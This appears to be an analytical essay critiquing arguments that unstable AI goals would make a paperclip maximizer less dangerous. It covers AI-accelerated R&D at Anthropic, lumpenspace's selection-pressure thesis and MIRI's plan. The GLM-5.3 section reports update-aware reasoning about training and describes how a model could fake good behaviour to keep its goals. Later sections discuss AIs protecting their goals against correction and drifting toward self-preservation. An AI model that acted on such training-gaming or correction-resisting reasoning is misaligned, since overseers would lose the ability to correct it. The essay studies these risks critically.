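TheAncientGeek's remark that AI research had largely failed to achieve self-improvement was fair in 2014, but it is now out of date. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to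 October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

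Unlike Lucy, which rewrites itself alone, the models do part of the work of building their successors, in a company whose staff decide what to train and how. But building a successor is one way an AI can improve itself, so the premise about failure now needs qualifying. The twofold figure doesn't affect the premise about goals, because it measures ability at tasks, not whether a new model has the same goals as the old one. In practice, Lucy's problem is now mainly one for people, who have to judge what goals a new model will have, possibly when it is more capable than they are.

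There is also some evidence about the gap between wanting to keep a goal and being able to. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training, which Højmark and Newman call update-aware reasoning. For example, the model considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and so become more likely in future. They noticed this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while reading transcripts from routine tests. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward.

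GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason in the same way. It could behave well during training so that training did not change its goals, and pursue them afterwards. This route to goal stability differs from Lucy's because the model would not need to design a successor or prove anything about one. It would only have to avoid doing anything that training would correct.

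GLM-5.3's reasoning is some evidence that a real system can act as if it wants to preserve a goal, as Bostrom's argument suggests. The evidence is ambiguous, because the model sometimes also considered what kind of agent it *wanted* to be, which is closer to Bostrom's third exception than to preserving a goal it already had. The reasoning is weaker evidence that a system can succeed in preserving its goals, because a model can be wrong about what its training will do. To test whether such reasoning works, researchers would have to train the model further and see whether its goals survived better with the reasoning than without it.

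## What unstable goals would mean for AI risk

If an AI cannot both improve itself and be sure of keeping its goals, TheAncientGeek thinks that prioritizing either one will not lead to the usual paperclip scenario. An AI that prioritizes stable goals will stop improving and will probably stay too weak to be dangerous. If it prioritizes improvement instead, its goals will keep changing, and it may pursue paperclips only for a while. This argument is conditional, since TheAncientGeek does not claim that unstable goals are particularly likely.

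### The exchange about paperclippers

The argument grew out of a disagreement over whether it matters how a paperclip maximizer comes about. One participant in *Superintelligence 9* suggested that people revise their goals because they never had a clear set of goals, and asked what knowledge could alter a goal that was well defined from the start. The next commenter asked why anyone would give an AI a well-defined goal, if paperclippers need one. The reply was that an AI with vague goals that changes its mind and becomes a paperclipper is "just about as bad as building a paperclipper directly", and that harmless AIs with vague goals aren't obviously easier to make than harmless AIs with clear ones.

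TheAncientGeek replied with three claims: paperclippers are dangerous only if they are fairly stable, paperclips are a very poor candidate for an attractor, and the good candidates are the goals the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expects AIs to converge on. When a participant asked about the second and third claims, TheAncientGeek responded with the long comment, which defends the claim about stability at some length but mostly restates the two about attractors. The thread shows no reply to it.

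The remark that changing into a paperclipper is "just about as bad" seems right if the AI then stays a paperclipper. If it soon changes again, the damage depends on what it does in the meantime.

### If the AI puts stability first

TheAncientGeek's claim that such an AI will stay weak assumes that it starts out weak and can become powerful only by rewriting its own mind. But an AI that refuses to alter itself could still earn money, pay people to work for it, and run thousands of copies of itself. An exact copy is no more complex than the original, so the AI wouldn't have to predict the behavior of a more complex successor, though it might hesitate even over a copy if it insisted on formal proof. It could also postpone self-improvement until it found a safe method, which would give it both stability and intelligence.

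In practice the AI may not get to choose, because developers decide when to train a more capable model. They may go ahead even if the current model would have judged the change unsafe for its goals.

An AI could also be dangerous before it thinks about its goals at all. In *No strong orthogonality from selection pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace doubts that a superintelligence would keep a stupid goal, but warns that a brittle system with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and capital could cause enormous failures. Lumpenspace thinks most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems. A commenter added that an AI might be expert at manufacturing paperclips but overestimate its ability to train other, less adaptable AIs to follow its goals. If these concerns are right, people would have to worry about the worst systems in use as well as the best.

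So the claim about weakness works against the scenario where a single weak AI makes itself superintelligent without help. It is much less convincing when the AI is already powerful by the time it first has to choose.

### If the AI puts improvement first

TheAncientGeek describes the other AI as on a random walk, where each step goes in an unpredictable direction. It might want paperclips at some point, but an AI that wants them briefly is "no threat", because the easiest ways to get more are to buy them or make them out of steel.

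A sensible agent would probably act in that order. But how much it could do before its goal changed depends on how fast it works. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person could do about nineteen years of human thinking in a week.

The AI might also foresee that its goal will change, which would give it a reason to hurry and to make sure that paperclip production continues after it loses interest. For example, it could build automatic factories with simple control programs that never improve themselves and so never drift. One commenter on lumpenspace's post, writing as an engineer, thought that someone with enough time, money and power could fix a sufficiently narrow goal permanently in a computer chip. With such a chip, an AI that wanted paperclips only temporarily could build a machine that pursued them permanently.

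The things an AI acquires for one goal remain useful for the next. An AI that wants paperclips this month and digits of pi next month can use computers, energy and freedom from interference in both months. Its final goals could change a lot while its conduct towards people stayed much the same. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require the final goal to last. An AI whose goals changed every few minutes might never finish anything, but if they changed once a year, the instability would offer little protection.

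An AI whose goals keep changing also takes a new risk with each goal. If it held fifty goals in succession, and each had an independent 2% chance of leading it to do something catastrophic and irreversible, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%. The figures are invented, but they show that such an AI could be dangerous even if its typical short-lived goal were harmless.

### Where the wandering would end

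TheAncientGeek expects that if the AI's goals settle anywhere, they will settle on "quasi evolutionary" ones that promote survival and reproduction. TheAncientGeek appeals to Omohundro, which makes this prediction sound better established than it is. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that advanced AIs of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. These drives serve whatever goal the AI already has, and one of them is to preserve that goal, so a paperclip maximizer with all of them would still aim to make paperclips.

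A paperclip-making AI would come to value survival instead of paperclips only if its drive to survive replaced the goal it once served, much as a miser comes to love money for its own sake. An AI that had changed in this way could look identical to one that hadn't for a long time, because both would protect themselves and gather resources. They would act differently if someone offered a trillion extra paperclips in exchange for the AI's destruction. An AI that still valued paperclips would accept if it could not otherwise make as many, while one that valued its survival above everything else would refuse.

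Natural selection could cause the replacement. If there are many AIs with varying goals, and each passes its goals on to its copies, the AIs that put the most effort into surviving and copying themselves will become more common. This works only in a population, and the AI in TheAncientGeek's comment seems to be alone. In the comments beneath Arbital's entry, Christiano suggested how something similar could happen inside a single agent. A powerful agent might contain many processes, and it might need constant effort to stop the ones that are good at spreading from crowding out the ones that serve its goal. Agents that only wanted to expand their influence could avoid some of this effort. Christiano offered this as one of several ways the strong form of the orthogonality thesis might fail, and did not predict that it would happen.

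Even if survival goals last longer than others, an AI need not spend most of its time on them. Suppose it keeps an ordinary goal for ten modifications on average and a survival goal for a thousand. If it adopted both kinds equally often, it would spend 99% of its time on survival. If it adopted ordinary goals a thousand times as often, it would spend only 9%. The attractor claim therefore depends on how often the AI adopts survival goals as well as how long it keeps them. TheAncientGeek says nothing about either.

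An agent's goals could also stop changing in a way that gives survival goals no special advantage. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* who had defended goal stability later added a correction, saying that Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with stable self-improving AIs because he thought unstable ones would most likely become stable eventually. A commenter in a 2022 LessWrong discussion, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, gave much the same account of Yudkowsky's view. Someone had objected that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but that this doesn't explain why an agent would come to have one. The commenter replied that more stable agents tend to be better at steering the future, so a process that makes an agent more powerful will tend to make its goals more stable too. Even an agent that starts without a stable goal has a reason to keep its current one, because it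 can usually expect to get more of what it wants if it continues to want it.

Nate Soares of MIRI similarly expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" and to become organised around some goal later. A commenter quotes this 2023 passage in *Seeking feedback on a critique of the paperclip maximizer*.

If this is right, the AI will keep whichever goal it happens to have when it becomes able to protect its goals. That goal is unlikely to be making paperclips, because there are so many other possible goals. For the same reason, it is unlikely to be human welfare unless people have done something to make it so. TheAncientGeek may therefore be right that an AI is unlikely to settle on paperclips, without having given any reason to expect a better outcome.

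### Selection pressure

The 2026 post by lumpenspace develops the attractor idea further, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land. Land holds that competition leads agents to want self-preservation, more resources and greater intelligence, whatever they wanted at first. Lumpenspace writes that if there is an ultimate attractor, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself".

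The main argument is that keeping its goal would handicap a paperclipper. It has to preserve the everyday idea of a bent piece of wire while its understanding of physics changes completely, and keep translating between the two. It must also turn down changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. lumpenspace thinks it may lose a hard enough contest to rivals that pursue power or intelligence directly. lumpenspace grants that a paperclipper could do science and collect computers in order to make paperclips, but doubts that this arrangement would survive long reflection and competition.

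This is a better argument than TheAncientGeek's bare assertion, because lumpenspace explains what would push goals in a particular direction. But it depends on how large the handicap is, which lumpenspace doesn't estimate. In Christiano's model of two projects racing for control, a 5% handicap hardly changes the odds unless the race is long. One AI might also win the race outright, which lumpenspace calls the real crux, since an AI with a stupid goal would then need to win only once. lumpenspace answers that even a sole ruler would need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. When a commenter asked whether staying in control might not be that hard, lumpenspace pointed to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and still decayed. But empires consist of people with their own goals, so they are a doubtful guide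 to a single AI that can inspect and rewrite its parts. And if staying in power takes intelligence, a paperclipper has a good reason to want intelligence as a means to making paperclips.

Other commenters questioned the direction of the pressure. One noted that ants are very successful without being clever, and that vast numbers of simple, quickly mutating programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Ants fit TheAncientGeek's prediction about survival and reproduction better than lumpenspace's prediction about intelligence. Another commenter objected to the suggestion that a reflective AI would give up its goal on noticing that the goal was an accident of training, because the commenter still cared about their own values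 despite their being an accident of evolution.

The sharpest criticism was that the post attacks a claim that is not part of the orthogonality thesis. One critic wrote that the thesis is about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, a claim the critic called "trivially false". lumpenspace responded with a poll from the Effective Altruism Forum in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The sample is small, and a common misreading would not make the thesis false. The critic is right about the thesis, but lumpenspace's prediction about real AIs has to be judged separately. lumpenspace names some results that would count against that prediction, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal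 training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.

Neither version of the attractor argument implies that AI would be safe. lumpenspace agreed with a commenter that peaceful coexistence was not likely. TheAncientGeek concedes that goals of survival and reproduction don't strongly imply friendliness, but says that any unfriendliness would at least be of a familiar kind, in which humans lose a competition for resources. That is not very comforting, because an artificial agent could far surpass everyone else. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* contrasted this elsewhere in the thread with evolved agents, which have reasons to return favours because they are roughly equal to one another. Christiano thought most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail were "bad news, perhaps very bad news".

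### Fixed goals and MIRI's approach

TheAncientGeek argues that MIRI's plan to give an AI permanent friendly goals depends on goal stability, but so does the paperclipper, MIRI's favourite example of a dangerous AI. If stable goals are unavailable, neither the plan nor the paperclipper is possible. TheAncientGeek infers that losing stability "does not appear to make AI more dangerous".

That doesn't follow without some estimate of how the two losses compare. Let *f* be the probability that an AI with stable goals would be friendly, and assume that a stable unfriendly AI would always cause a catastrophe. The risk from a stable AI is then 1 − *f*. Let *d* be the probability that an AI with unstable goals would cause a catastrophe. Instability makes AI safer only if

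*d* < 1 − *f*.

If people have little idea how to specify friendly goals, *f* might be 10%, and instability would help as long as *d* was below 90%. If they had nearly solved the problem and *f* was 95%, *d* would have to be below 5%. TheAncientGeek's inference is therefore more plausible the more one expects MIRI's method to fail. Someone who expects the method to work would be giving up a good outcome for a random walk.

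TheAncientGeek also sees an advantage in goals that can't be made permanent, because a plan based on rigid goals has to get something exactly right the first time. That is a fair criticism of the plan. But people can recover from a mistake in an AI's goals only if they can notice it and change the goals themselves, and drift doesn't give them that ability. An AI whose goals changed by accident might still resist every attempt to correct them, because at each moment it would have a reason to protect its current goals. It could also start with good goals and lose them through drift.
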